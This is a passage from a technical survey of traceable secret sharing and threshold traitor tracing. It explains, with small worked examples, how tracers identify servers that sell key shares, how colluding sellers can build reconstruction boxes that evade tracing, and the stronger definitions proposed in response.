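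*Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) removes this role. Its versions of the Shamir and Blakley schemes have no private tracing key. A threshold number of servers have to cooperate to trace a box, and anyone can verify the result. The sellers have every reason to refuse, so with five servers, a threshold of three and two sellers, all three honest servers have to take part.

The same conflict arises when a dealer publishes data that lets outsiders check the shares, since a box can run the same checks and reject made-up shares. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the dealer create dummy shares during the original sharing. The published data also covers the dummies, and nobody can distinguish them from real shares, so the tracer can later use them as test inputs. Luong and colleagues also claim protection against a dealer who tries to frame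 a server. With 32 to 256 parties, their prototype took 0.23 to 78 seconds on ordinary hardware to trace a box and 0.13 to 26 seconds to verify the result. Those times are short enough for practical use, but the security guarantees assume a box that always reconstructs correctly.

### Hyperplanes and tracing with one query

Blakley's 1979 scheme uses geometry instead of polynomials. The secret is a point in t-dimensional space, and each share is a hyperplane through that point (a line if t = 2, a plane if t = 3). Any t hyperplanes in general position meet at a single point. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's second scheme extends this idea and needs only one successful query to trace a box.

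A simplified version in two dimensions shows why one query is enough. Let the secret be the point (6, 2) modulo 17, and let three servers hold lines through it:

- server A: y = 3x + 1
- server B: y = 5x + 6
- server C: y = x + 13

Server A sells a box that contains its line. The tracer makes up a line, y = 2x + 9, and enters it. The box outputs the point where the two lines meet, (8, 8). This point is on A's line, because 3 × 8 + 1 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. At x = 8, B's line has y = 12 and C's has y = 4, so neither contains the output. B's and C's lines meet A's line only at the secret, so they can't contain any other point the box outputs. In more dimensions, an honest server's hyperplane contains the output only by rare coincidence.

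Shamir's scheme needs more queries because the box outputs a single number, which reveals less than the coordinates of a point. Tracing with a single query also works against a box that stops after its first answer. Baghery and colleagues object that tracing methods that compare two answers fail against such a box.

The drawback is that anyone who holds the tracing key can use it to test a guess at the secret. The key must let the tracer check whether the output lies on a particular server's hyperplane without revealing the hyperplanes themselves, since t of them reveal the secret. But the same check also works on a guessed point. For example, a key holder who guesses (6, 2) can confirm the guess by checking that the point lies on the lines of A, B and C.

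This is harmless if the secret is a random 128-bit key, which nobody will guess. But if the secret is a password or one of a few known versions of a document, the tracer could find it by trying each candidate, so the Shamir version is safer.

### Remainders and unequal servers

Boneh, Partap and Rotem left open whether a third classical family of schemes, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, could be traceable. The theorem states that a number's remainders modulo several coprime moduli (no two of which share a factor) determine the number if it is smaller than the product of the moduli. Hoffmann found a way to trace Mignotte's scheme, which belongs to this family. The dealer draws a secret modulus for each server from a large public pool, and the server's share is that modulus and the secret's remainder modulo it.

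In a small example, the pool is 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, the threshold is 2, and secrets lie between 23 and 143. If the secret is 100, a server with modulus 13 holds the remainder 9 and a server with modulus 17 holds 15. The only number in the permitted range with both remainders is 100.

Now the first server sells a box that contains (13, 9). The tracer picks the modulus 19 and enters it twice, first with the remainder 4 and then with the remainder 11. The box outputs 61 and 87. Both outputs leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 13, because the box combines every input with the same leaked share. Their difference, 26, is therefore a multiple of 13, and no other number in the pool divides it. If a box contains several shares, all their moduli divide the difference, so two successful queries are enough however many sellers there are. The tracer has to try again whenever its made-up remainder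 leads to a number outside the permitted range.

Hoffmann's preprint gives a more complicated calculation. The tracer solves u = X + zqY and u′ = X + z′qY in whole numbers, where q is the tracer's modulus, z and z′ are the remainders it entered, and u and u′ are the outputs. It then looks for pool members that divide X. The derivation appears to swap two coefficients of the Chinese remainder formula, and the equations have no solution if the box works properly. In the example, they would require 26 = 133Y, which no whole number Y satisfies. Comparing the outputs directly avoids the problem, and the rest of the analysis seems to carry over.

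To turn a leaked share into evidence, the tracer must link it to a server. The dealer pairs each server's share with a random κ-bit string and records a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of the two. The tracer knows the leaked share, so it only has to try all 2^κ strings. A forger also has to guess the modulus from a pool of 2^κ, which makes 2^(2κ) combinations. Hoffmann argues that tracing is rare and needn't be fast.

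Her argument is only partly right. With κ = 40, a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second can try all the strings in about two minutes, but a forger has only 2^80 combinations to try, well below the 2^128 that cryptographers usually aim for. Reaching 2^128 requires κ = 64, and the same machine would then need 58 years to try all the strings. Hoffmann also suggests giving a trusted authority the list of servers and moduli, which removes the long search but requires the servers to trust the authority not to frame them.

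The scheme also provides weaker privacy. The server with modulus 13 holds the secret's remainder, 9, which narrows the 119 possible secrets to nine. The dealer can keep enough candidates by using larger numbers, so the scheme suits random keys better than guessable secrets.

Its main attraction is that servers needn't count equally. A server with a much larger modulus holds more information about the secret and needs fewer partners to recover it. A dealer could give a well-guarded data centre twice the weight of a small provider. The dealer can also prevent particular groups from recovering the secret by giving their members moduli with common factors. In an example that Hoffmann takes from earlier work, servers 1 and 2 can recover the secret together, and so can servers 3 and 4, but 1 and 3 cannot. Her theorem covers only the version with equal servers. For the others, she describes how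 to adapt the choice of moduli and warns that tracing may take more attempts. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extends the black-box model to arbitrary rules about which groups may recover the secret, with a scheme whose security doesn't depend on limits to the sellers' computing power.

| Scheme | Share size | Successful queries needed if the box never errs | What the tracing key reveals about the secret |
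|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir version | Twice the secret | Two per seller | Nothing |
| Blakley version | Twice the secret | One | Confirms or refutes a guess |
| Hoffmann's version | Twice a standard Mignotte share, which is smaller than the secret | Two | Confirms or refutes a guess, after up to about 2^2κ hash computations |

### The condition that the box outputs the whole secret

All three methods do arithmetic on the box's output, so the output has to be the secret itself. Suppose servers 3 and 5 sell a box that only reports whether the secret is odd or even. In the first round of the Shamir example, the outputs 11 and 15 both become "odd", so the tracer can't compute the difference of 4 that it needs. The definition excludes such boxes by requiring that the box output the complete secret with probability ε, but the 2021 definition includes them.

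The argument for this condition is that Alice's secret is typically a cryptographic key, and a few bits of a 128-bit key are useless, so sellers have to provide the whole key to attract buyers. Under that assumption, the tracer loses little by ignoring boxes that reveal less, and the servers' shares are 128 times smaller than in the 2021 scheme.

The defence is weaker when part of the secret is valuable in itself. Someone who wants Alice's dataset might pay for half of it. Even when the secret is a key, the customer may only want what the key can do. A box could reconstruct a signing key internally and output signed documents, and the tracer would never see the number it needs. In *Traceable Verifiable Random Functions*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2025) adapt their technique to one such case. They trace boxes that use leaked key shares to compute the outputs of a keyed function without revealing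 the key.

Later definitions also drop the condition. The model of Goyal, Jain and Partap requires only that a box distinguish between two secrets, according to Farràs and Guiot (2026) in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*. Farràs and Guiot also prove an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries.

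## Reconstruction programs that escape tracing, and stronger definitions

Each tracing guarantee covers only boxes that meet its definition of a working box, and sellers can build other kinds. In a paper for the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT 2026, Goyal, Jain and Partap show that it is easy to build boxes for which all earlier guarantees fail. They propose stronger definitions that no earlier scheme meets, and new schemes that do.

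### Boxes made for one customer

A box needs further shares before it can output the secret, so a definition has to specify whose shares the box must work with. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2024 model to secrets that are quantum states. It defines a box as good if the box recovers the secret with probability at least ε when given the missing shares from randomly chosen servers outside the coalition. This test suits a box on open sale, but it works badly for one built for a particular buyer.

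Suppose there are 100 servers and the threshold is 51. Twenty-five servers build a box for a customer who has stolen the shares of 26 particular others, and they program it to reject all other inputs. The box always works for this customer. But there are about 10^20 ways to choose 26 of the remaining 75 servers, so a random choice is almost never the right group. The box therefore fails the random test, and a guarantee that covers only boxes that do well on that test does not apply to it.

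Such a box has to recognise its customer's shares. If the servers' points are public, it can check them directly. In the 2024 Shamir version the points are secret, but the customer can give the sellers a hash of each of her points. The box then hashes every point it receives and answers only if all 26 match, which a tracer's made-up points never do. The 2024 argument that a box works equally well on made-up and genuine shares assumes that the sellers know nothing about anyone else's share, which is false once the customer has given them these hashes.

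As Farràs and Guiot describe the model in their 2026 preprint, Goyal and colleagues label each box with a set I of servers, and the box only has to distinguish between two secrets when it receives those servers' shares. Under this measure, the box for one customer counts as perfect.

### When a seller's share is also an input

How much a tracer can achieve depends on whether the label may overlap with the set J of servers that built the box. If the two sets must be disjoint, Farràs and Guiot call the guarantee ∅-strong traceability, and Goyal and colleagues have a scheme that achieves it. If the sets may overlap, the guarantee is strong traceability, which Goyal and colleagues prove impossible.

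In the example modulo 17, servers 3 and 5 build a box for a buyer who will hold the shares of servers 5 and 7, so server 5's share is common to both sides. The box contains server 3's share and does nothing until the user enters (5, 7), which is server 5's share. It then combines all three shares and outputs 6. Server 5's share works as a password, so a tracer who tests the box only with shares from outside the coalition never gets an answer. A dealer with complete records could unlock this box by trying each server's share in turn, but the impossibility result means that no scheme can trace every box of this kind.

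In the 2024 schemes, sellers cannot safely escape tracing by issuing such a password with every sale, because the password is itself evidence. A customer who receives (5, 7) learns server 5's secret point, and if she works for Alice, the judge can convict server 5 without testing the box. The trick is therefore safe only with a customer the sellers trust, ideally one of themselves.

Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, found a similar gap in threshold decryption, where a committee of servers jointly holds a decryption key. The standard definition assumes the colluders sell their box to an outsider, and existing tracing techniques are inherently vulnerable if the colluders sell it to a committee member instead. Bormet and colleagues address this by identifying several traitors rather than one.

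### Rules other than thresholds

A threshold treats all servers alike, but a dealer may want a rule such as "the auditor and any two providers from different countries". An access structure is the collection of groups authorised to recover the secret. The only restriction is that an authorised group must stay authorised when it gains a server. With five servers there are 7,579 possible rules, and only five are thresholds.

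Goyal and colleagues cover every rule that a monotone circuit (a network of AND and OR gates) can express. They found that the natural adaptations of the old definitions are vacuous in this setting.

For example, suppose ten companies run 20 servers each, and recovering the secret takes the shares of all 20 servers of any one company. A coalition holding the shares of ten servers at one company sells a box that always recovers the secret when given the shares of that company's other ten. If a tester draws ten shares at random from the 190 servers outside the coalition, the chance of drawing the right ones is about one in 13 quadrillion. The recovery rule makes almost every draw useless, even though the sellers did nothing to restrict the box. A definition based on random draws would therefore class even the best possible box as a failure, so its guarantee would be true but apply to no box.

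Goyal and colleagues offer two constructions. One needs only one-way functions, a modest assumption that underlies most of cryptography. The other also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of equal size behave identically, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers know how to do this in theory, but the known methods are far too slow to use in practice. Farràs and Guiot associate ∅-strong traceability with the construction that uses obfuscation, and they report that Goyal and colleagues left open which assumptions it requires. This suggests that the construction that needs only one-way functions meets a weaker definition.

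Farràs and Guiot answer the open question in a preprint, with an information-theoretic scheme for ∅-strong traceability. The scheme is secure however much computing power the sellers have, so ∅-strong traceability doesn't require obfuscation.

For some access structures, every known information-theoretic secret-sharing scheme (one that makes no computational assumptions), traceable or not, needs shares whose size grows exponentially with the number of servers. This hardly matters for five servers, but it could rule the approach out for a hundred servers with a complicated access structure.

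### Hiding the rule from the servers

In their own EUROCRYPT paper, Farràs and Guiot handle general access structures without labels by hiding the access structure from the servers. The sellers then don't know which groups can recover the secret, so they can't easily tailor a box to one of those groups.

The box must also be unable to tell whose shares it receives, or it could still refuse to work for anyone but its intended customer. Farràs and Guiot therefore draw on anonymous secret sharing, introduced by Bishop and others in 2025, in which a share does not reveal who holds it. The random points in the 2024 Shamir version serve a similar purpose. Farràs and Guiot propose stronger definitions of anonymity and build an information-theoretic scheme that satisfies them for arbitrary access structures. Their stated goal is to trace a box to at least one of the sellers, whereas the 2024 definition,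 as Hoffmann restates it, requires the complete list.

Secrecy about the rule makes selling harder in another way, since a seller who doesn't know the rule can't say which other shares the customer needs. But it also complicates legitimate use, because the servers can't tell on their own whether enough of them are present. The dealer or someone she trusts has to call the right group together, and every such call reveals something about the rule to the servers. Companies that negotiate a joint custody contract will probably want the rule written into it, in which case the hidden model doesn't apply.

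Farràs and Guiot's preprint adds a compromise, hidden mildly strong traceability, which relaxes the impossible strong requirement. They describe it as a practically relevant bridge between the strong and hidden models, and again give an information-theoretic scheme for general access structures.

### Boxes that remember earlier queries

Most tracing methods query a box many times and assume it behaves the same way each time. A box that keeps state can change its behaviour based on earlier inputs. It might shut down after one answer, as Baghery and colleagues objected, or stay silent until a customer enters an agreed series of meaningless shares. Farràs and Guiot's preprint considers tracing for boxes of this general kind and proves an impossibility result.

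This is compatible with Boneh, Partap and Rotem's Blakley version, which can trace a box that stops after one correct answer. The Blakley method depends on getting that answer, while a general guarantee would have to cover boxes that use their memory to withhold it. Memory can also prevent the tracer from repeating a query. Suppose a box answers correctly half of the time. If it has no memory, the tracer can repeat the query until it gets a correct answer. If it shuts down after the first attempt, the sellers escape in half of all cases.

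An investigator who has the program itself can save a copy and restore it before each query, so that it retains nothing from earlier queries. This works even if the code is too obfuscated to read, unless the program runs on tamper-resistant hardware or stores its memory elsewhere. The main difficulty is an online service that runs on the sellers' own machine, because nobody else can reset it.

### A dealer who distributes bad shares

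All the guarantees so far assume that the dealer hands out valid shares. If Alice gives server 7 a wrong value, by mistake or on purpose, server 7 can't tell, and any reconstruction that uses its share will fail.

Verifiable secret sharing lets servers check what they receive. In Feldman's version, which dates from 1987, the dealer publishes a disguised form of each coefficient of her polynomial. In the example modulo 17 the coefficients are 6, 2 and 1. The dealer can use powers of 64 modulo 103, which repeat after every 17 steps, and publish these three numbers:

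- 64⁶ = 81
- 64² = 79
- 64¹ = 64

Server 7 computes 81 × 79⁷ × 64⁴⁹, which is 64 modulo 103. Written as a power of 64, this product has exponent 6 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 49, the polynomial's value at 7, so it should equal 64 raised to the power of server 7's share. The share is 1, so the check succeeds. If the dealer had sent 2 instead, server 7 would have got 64² = 79 and noticed the error. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the coefficients from their disguised forms.

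Anyone can still test a guess at the secret against its disguised form, so Feldman's method is safe only for secrets that are hard to guess. Pedersen's method removes this weakness by adding a second number to each share.

A box can use such published checks to reject a tracer's made-up shares, so Baghery and colleagues use a different tracing method, which they call traceable verifiable secret sharing.

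In their schemes, each server draws a random number and adds it to its share. The dealer and the other servers see only a commitment to this number, which fixes it without revealing it. During reconstruction, a server publishes its share, or a value computed from it, with a proof that the value is genuine and that the server knows the underlying share. The procedure returns all valid contributions with their proofs, even if there are too few to recover the secret, so an outsider can tell who took part. A dishonest dealer can't frame a server because the dealer doesn't know the server's random number.

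The overhead is small. With Feldman's method, a share grows from one to two times the size of the secret, and with Pedersen's, from two to three times. The servers also need a secure broadcast channel, and a majority of them must be honest. The servers' points stay public, which is convenient in protocols where servers generate a key together and must know one another's points.

The method has a serious gap as protection against sales. The dealer splits the secret without knowing the personal numbers, so recovering the secret can't depend on them. Bob can sell his Shamir value alone, and Trudy can check it against the dealer's published numbers. This is the same problem as the removable serial number. Baghery and colleagues argue that buyers will insist on complete shares because the application where they want to use them will require verification. That may be true if the shares are useful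 only inside a system that checks them, but it doesn't help if Trudy only wants the secret.

Qiao and colleagues' quantum scheme appears to have a similar weakness. It identifies leaked shares by tags in auxiliary registers, which the box is assumed to return with the secret, but sellers have a strong incentive to build a box that discards them.

Luong and colleagues' dummy-share scheme keeps the black-box approach. Anyone can verify the distribution, even if the dealer and the servers are malicious. In their prototype this took about 14 milliseconds for 32 parties and 107 for 256. The protection against framing doesn't depend on an honest dealer, but the tracing guarantee holds only if she distributed the shares honestly. This division of risk seems fair, because a dealer who cheats mainly reduces her own chances of catching a leaker.

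Tracing time may be a bigger concern for large groups. Luong and colleagues say it grows quadratically with the number of parties, so tracing should take 64 times as long with eight times as many parties. In their prototype, tracing took about 340 times as long with 256 parties as with 32.

### Tracing without a designated tracer

A designated tracer with a private key is another party the servers have to trust. In the collaborative traceable secret sharing scheme of Dey and colleagues, at least t servers do the tracing together instead. Dey and colleagues report that shares are only slightly larger than in the classical schemes and that tracing takes polynomial time.

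Spreading the tracing power over t servers adds little danger, since any t servers can already recover the secret. The drawback is that t servers have to help with tracing. If f of the n servers are sellers, the others can trace without them only if n − f is at least t. There can be as many as t − 1 sellers, so the dealer needs at least 2t − 1 servers to be sure of having t honest ones. With five servers, a threshold of 4 and three sellers, the two honest servers can't trace the box without help from sellers.

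Before this scheme, Hoffmann had introduced a definition in 2024, which she calls semi-public, that requires no private tracing key. The tracer in her remainder scheme works alone but must do the long search for a server's random string. A dealer who wants to avoid a designated tracer can thus choose between cooperation among servers and a long computation. The computation seems preferable when the servers have commercial ties, because honest companies may hesitate to help convict a partner.

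| Scheme | Evidence or box that it covers | Access structure | Main assumption | Who can trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, 2021 | Submitted values and a box that distinguishes two secrets | Threshold of at least 4 | One-way functions, secure two-party computation, a public-key register | The dealer |
| Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024 | Box with fewer than t shares that outputs the whole secret | Threshold | One-way functions, a trusted dealer | Holder of the tracing key |
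| Hoffmann, 2024 | As in the row above | Threshold; adaptations for unequal servers | A secure hash function | Anyone who can carry out the search |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2026 | Labelled box that distinguishes two secrets | Any monotone circuit | One-way functions; also obfuscation for ∅-strong traceability | A designated tracer |
| Farràs and Guiot, EUROCRYPT paper | Box without a label | General, hidden from the servers | No computational assumption | A designated tracer |
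| Farràs and Guiot, 2026 preprint | Labelled box whose label excludes the sellers; also a relaxed hidden model | General | No computational assumption | A designated tracer |
| Baghery and colleagues | Published shares with proofs | Threshold | Discrete logarithms, an honest majority | Anyone who sees the published shares |
| Luong and colleagues | Box that checks its inputs and never errs | Threshold | Discrete logarithms, honest distribution for tracing | Whoever holds the dummy shares |
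| Dey and colleagues | Box with fewer than t shares that outputs the secret | Threshold | At least t servers cooperate | Any t servers together |
| Qiao and colleagues | Quantum box that returns the secret with its tags | Threshold | Encryption and hashing that withstand quantum computers | Holder of the tracing key |

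## Tracing leaks from shares used in computation or decryption

A traceable scheme protects a secret only while the servers store it. Once they compute on their shares, each server also holds a share of every intermediate value, and Bob can sell those shares instead. If one step of the computation copies Alice's input into ordinary Shamir shares, Trudy will ask for the Shamir shares, and Alice will have no evidence against anyone.

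### Why ordinary protocols fail on traceable shares

Standard MPC depends on linearity, the property that lets servers add secrets by adding their shares. The shares in the 2021 scheme of Goyal and colleagues lack this property because they hide each bit as the inner product of a string and a mask. For example, the string 1011 and the mask 0110 hide the bit 1, as do the string 1000 and the mask 1100. The two bits add up to 0 modulo 2, but adding the strings and the masks position by position gives 0011 and 1010, whose inner product is 1. The error comes from multiplying each string by the other bit's mask, and a server can't correct it because it doesn't know the masks.

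At every step, the servers could instead run a small protocol that recovers the two operands, computes the result and shares it again in traceable form. But they would hold shares inside that protocol too, so it would also have to be traceable.

### Sharing the circuit instead of the input

Goyal and colleagues avoid this circularity by sharing the computation instead of the input. They write the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice does most of her work offline, before she knows her input.

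She draws a random mask bit for every wire in the circuit. For a gate g with input masks r₁ and r₂ and output mask r₃, she writes a table with four entries. The entry at (a, b) is g(a ⊕ r₁, b ⊕ r₂) ⊕ r₃, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. She then splits every entry among the servers with the traceable scheme. For an AND gate with masks 1, 0 and 1, the table is:

| Masked inputs (a, b) | Real inputs | AND of the real inputs | Entry |
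|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the online phase, Alice learns that both her inputs are 1 and sends every server the masked pair (0, 1). The servers reconstruct only the entry at (0, 1), which is 0, and return it. Alice adds the output mask and gets 1, the correct answer. In a larger circuit, the 0 would be a masked input to the next gate. The masks are random, so the servers learn nothing about Alice's inputs from the three bits they see.

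Trudy would want the three entries that the servers did not open. In the complete table, only the 0 at (0, 1) differs from the other entries. The entry that differs in an AND table always belongs to the real inputs (1, 1), so she could work out the input masks and read Alice's inputs from the masked pair. But the servers hold the unopened entries as traceable shares, so selling those shares is as risky as selling shares of a stored secret.

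To trace a box, Alice changes the unopened entries one at a time until they all equal the opened one. After three changes the table no longer depends on the real inputs, so she can switch to a different pair of inputs without affecting the box. Three more changes produce a proper table for the new pair. A box that distinguishes the two pairs with advantage ε must distinguish the tables before and after at least one of the six changes with advantage at least ε/6. Each change replaces one shared value with another, which the original tracing algorithm can handle.

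### What happens in a large computation

For a circuit with |C| gates, the proof allows for 8|C| changes. The tracing probability becomes Ω(a/(|C| + b)), where a and b are the same as for stored secrets and |C| replaces the 1 in the denominator. In the earlier example with five servers, a threshold of 4 and an advantage of 0.5, a million gates reduce the expression from 0.625 to 1.25/1,000,001, or about one in a million, ignoring the hidden constant. With the constants from the formal theorems, the bound is closer to one in 13 million.

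This guarantee is below 1% even for 200 gates, which is too small to deter anybody. But it is a lower limit that allows for a box whose reaction is spread thinly over the whole circuit. A simple box that reads Alice's input from one gate's table reacts only to the six changes in that table, so its formal bound is about one in ten regardless of the circuit's size. Trudy would have to extract a little information from each of very many gates to get near the lower limit, and the theorem doesn't show whether a useful box can do that.

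The storage and computation required are a more definite obstacle. With λ = 128, each one-bit entry takes up 4,096 bytes on every server, so a million gates take up about 16 gigabytes. The tables also work for only one input, because a second input under the same masks would reveal which bits had changed. Preparing the tables takes Alice far more work than evaluating the circuit herself, but her online work is then faster because it depends only on the length of the input and output.

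A large circuit also makes it easier to forge evidence against a server. In the million-gate example, each server has 512 million secret strings, and a forger could frame it by guessing any one of them. This would take about 2^99 attempts instead of 2^128, which is still infeasible. The protocol assumes that the servers compute correctly, so it needs other methods to catch a server that sends wrong values.

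### Tracing a decoder

Tracing works much better when the computation is decryption. In threshold decryption, each server uses its share of the key to compute a decryption share of a ciphertext, and any t of these decryption shares together yield the message.

One application is an encrypted mempool, which keeps a blockchain's pending transactions secret until their order is final. Some designs share the decryption key among the committee that approves blocks, so that two thirds of its members can decrypt together. A trader who could decrypt early could profit from other people's orders, and would pay committee members for the ability. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, CRYPTO 2024) describes this as a risk-free profit for the members, since nothing they sell identifies them. The paper shows how to trace a decoder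 sold this way, meaning a program that takes ciphertexts and returns messages.

Unlike the methods for stored secrets, this one works against t or more sellers. A program that only prints a stored secret needn't contain any shares, but a decoder must decrypt new ciphertexts, so it has to contain key material. The tracer can feed it specially made ciphertexts, as in pay television, and identify at least one seller.

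Ordinary threshold decryption offers no basis for tracing leaks, because any t servers can compute and sell either the master key or an innocent server's key share. A traceable scheme must therefore give the servers keys that stay partly independent of one another even when t servers collude.

### Fingerprinting codes

The independence comes from a fingerprinting code, which gives every server a different string of bits. If several servers combine their strings into a new one, they can choose freely where their bits differ, but where their bits all agree, they must either keep that bit or make it unreadable. The code includes a method for tracing the new string to at least one of them.

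A code by Boneh and Shaw shows how this is possible. It divides the positions into blocks, and a server has the same bit throughout a block:

| Server | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each block contains many positions, and the dealer secretly shuffles all of them. Suppose servers 5 and 11 collude. Both have 0 in block 1 and 1 in block 4, so they have no choice there. Their bits differ in blocks 2 and 3, but they can't tell these blocks apart. If they write a 1 at half of the differing positions, the proportion of 1s in the four blocks will be about 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The jump between blocks 1 and 2 incriminates server 5, the only server with different bits in those blocks. The jump between blocks 3 and 4 incriminates server 11 in the same way.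 Server 7 isn't incriminated because there is no such jump between blocks 2 and 3.

The best codes that Boneh and colleagues cite grow in length roughly with the square of the number of servers. With an error probability of 2^−128 and leaving out constants, their formula gives thousands of positions for five servers and tens of millions for a hundred.

### A ciphertext with two halves

To use such a code for encryption, the dealer creates a left key and a right key for every position. A server receives the left key where its bit is 0 and the right key where its bit is 1. The sender picks a random position and encrypts the message under each of its two keys, so every server can decrypt one half of the ciphertext.

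This works when each server can decrypt alone, but it fails when decryption requires a threshold of servers. If servers 3 and 7 have left keys and server 5 has a right key, their decryption shares belong to different halves and can't be combined. Boneh and colleagues solve this with bipartite threshold encryption, in which any t servers can decrypt whichever halves they use. Servers that hold only left keys for a position must also be unable to tell whether the right half belongs to the same encryption, and vice versa.

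The construction uses powers of a public number g. For each position, the dealer draws secret numbers x, y and z, and makes Shamir shares sᵢ of x. Server i's left key would be sᵢ/y and its right key sᵢ/z. The sender draws a random r, computes a left half g^(yr) and a right half g^(zr), and encrypts the message with the session key g^(xr). A server raises its half to the power of its key, which cancels the y or z and gives g^(r·sᵢ) in both cases.

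In the earlier example, with the secret 6 and g = 64 modulo 103, let x = 6, y = 2, z = 3 and r = 5. The left half is then 100, the right half is 30 and the session key is 76.

| Server | Shamir share | Key, modulo 17 | Decryption share, modulo 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | left, 4/2 = 2 | 100² = 9 |
| 5 | 7 | right, 7/3 = 8 | 30⁸ = 64 |
| 7 | 1 | left, 1/2 = 9 | 100⁹ = 93 |

The weights for these three servers are 15, 16 and 4. Using them as exponents gives the session key, 9¹⁵ × 64¹⁶ × 93⁴ = 76 modulo 103.

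The tracer tests each position by replacing one or both halves with halves from an unrelated encryption. If the decoder behaves differently when only the left half is valid than when neither half is, some seller has a left key, and the tracer writes 0. If the decoder instead reacts to whether the right half is valid, the tracer writes 1. If neither change has a clear effect, the tracer marks the bit as unreadable. This takes about 49,000 queries per position for λ = 128. The sellers could have assembled the resulting string from their own strings, so the code's tracing method identifies at least one seller.

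The ciphertext stays short however many servers there are, because it contains only the position, two group elements (numbers like 100 and 30 above, but of realistic size) and the encrypted message. The public key has three elements per position. A second version uses pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, to reduce the public key to three elements in total, and its ciphertext has four elements. In both versions a server still stores at least one key element per position, which comes to around a gigabyte for a hundred servers. Boneh and colleagues consider large server keys reasonable for a mempool, where the keys, unlike the ciphertexts, don't go on a blockchain.

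### Decoders that the method doesn't cover

A group of fewer than t sellers can build a decoder that needs decryption shares from its customer. If the decoder works whenever it has enough shares, the tracer can clear the innocent servers one by one. Suppose the threshold t is 3 and servers 3 and 5 are the sellers. The decoder already contains server 3's key, so it still doesn't work when the tracer adds that server's decryption share. It does work when the tracer adds server 7's share, which shows that the decoder didn't already contain server 7's key and that server 7 is innocent.

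The sellers can prevent this by making the decoder accept only the exact number of missing shares, all from servers outside their group. Boneh and colleagues prove that tracing then takes exponentially many queries when the threshold is a third of the servers and the number of colluding servers is half the threshold. The difficulty matters mainly when there are many servers. With 60 servers and ten sellers, a random choice of ten servers avoids all the sellers about one time in seven. With 600 servers and a hundred sellers, a random choice of a hundred servers avoids them all about one time in 500 million. For such cases, Boneh and colleagues offer a weaker procedure that can confirm or refute whether a particular suspected group is responsible.

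Sellers can also keep the decoder and offer an anonymous decryption service, which they shut down as soon as they receive a malformed ciphertext. Boneh and colleagues reply that customers may not want this, because the sellers would see each message first and could trade on it themselves. This argument is convincing for mempools and auctions, where customers pay for early knowledge, but weaker for a confidential document, which doesn't lose its value to the customer when the sellers read it.

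### Public tracing and protection against quantum computers

The tracer in this scheme needs a secret key, because the sellers must not learn the order of the positions. If servers 5 and 11 knew which positions belonged to which block, they could write 0s in block 2 and 1s in block 3, so that the only jump would incriminate server 7. Whoever generates the keys knows this order and every server's keys, so they could frame any server.

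Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, object to this concentration of power in a system meant to distribute trust. In their scheme, anyone can trace a decoder with the public key alone. Each position has Q keys instead of two, one for each letter of a larger alphabet, and the scheme uses codes in which the string closest to the sellers' combined string always belongs to a seller. The ciphertext has a part for each letter. The tracer replaces these parts with random ones, one after another. When the decoder's success rate drops, the letter whose part was just replaced is in some seller's string.

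Canard, Papon and Phan's *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* adapted this design to lattice problems in 2026. These problems are believed to resist a large quantum computer, which could break the schemes based on powers and pairings. Here, a server's key is its share minus a secret vector for its letter, and the matching part of the ciphertext restores that vector. Each server also adds a large random error to its decryption share to hide its key, so the scheme must use numbers more than 128 bits long.

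Public tracing requires larger ciphertexts. The number of letters grows roughly with the square of the number of sellers the code can handle, so 67 sellers would require thousands of ciphertext parts instead of two. The stated parameters also cover only very accurate decoders. With λ = 128, a decoder made by up to four sellers must guess an encrypted bit correctly more than 93% of the time to be covered, and one made by 67 sellers more than 99.5%. A group of 67 could therefore avoid the guarantee by making their decoder fail once in a hundred attempts, which few customers would mind.

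An earlier lattice scheme, *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025), has smaller shares but requires a secret tracing key. According to Canard and colleagues, it also leaves a gap between the number of servers that can learn something about the key and the number needed to decrypt. A group whose size falls in that gap gains information without risk of being traced.

Canard and colleagues also describe follow-up schemes based on pairings. One adds security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which an attacker submits its own ciphertexts and learns from how the servers decrypt them. The 2024 scheme doesn't cover such attacks, although anyone can submit a ciphertext to a mempool. Two other follow-up schemes remove the trusted party that generates the keys, which should also remove that party's ability to frame servers. One of these two can identify up to t sellers,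 but its security proof treats the underlying arithmetic as an idealised black box.

*Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) proves limits on how many sellers tracing can identify, but leaves several questions open. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* (Bormet and Othman, 2026) continues the work on decoders sold to other committee members.

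### The missing case of linear shares

There is a gap between efficient schemes for decryption and a protocol that handles any circuit but is too inefficient to use. No scheme published up to October 2026 appears to make linear shares traceable throughout a general computation.

The Shamir version of traceable storage from 2024 comes close to supporting computation on shares. If the dealer uses the same secret points for every secret, the shares are linear. Multiplication is harder because the usual method openly reconstructs a value each time, which would expose the points that serve as evidence. To avoid this, the servers would have to hide their points inside another secure computation at every multiplication, and the existing tracing proofs don't cover the shares they would hold there.

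## Covert security and publicly verifiable proof of cheating

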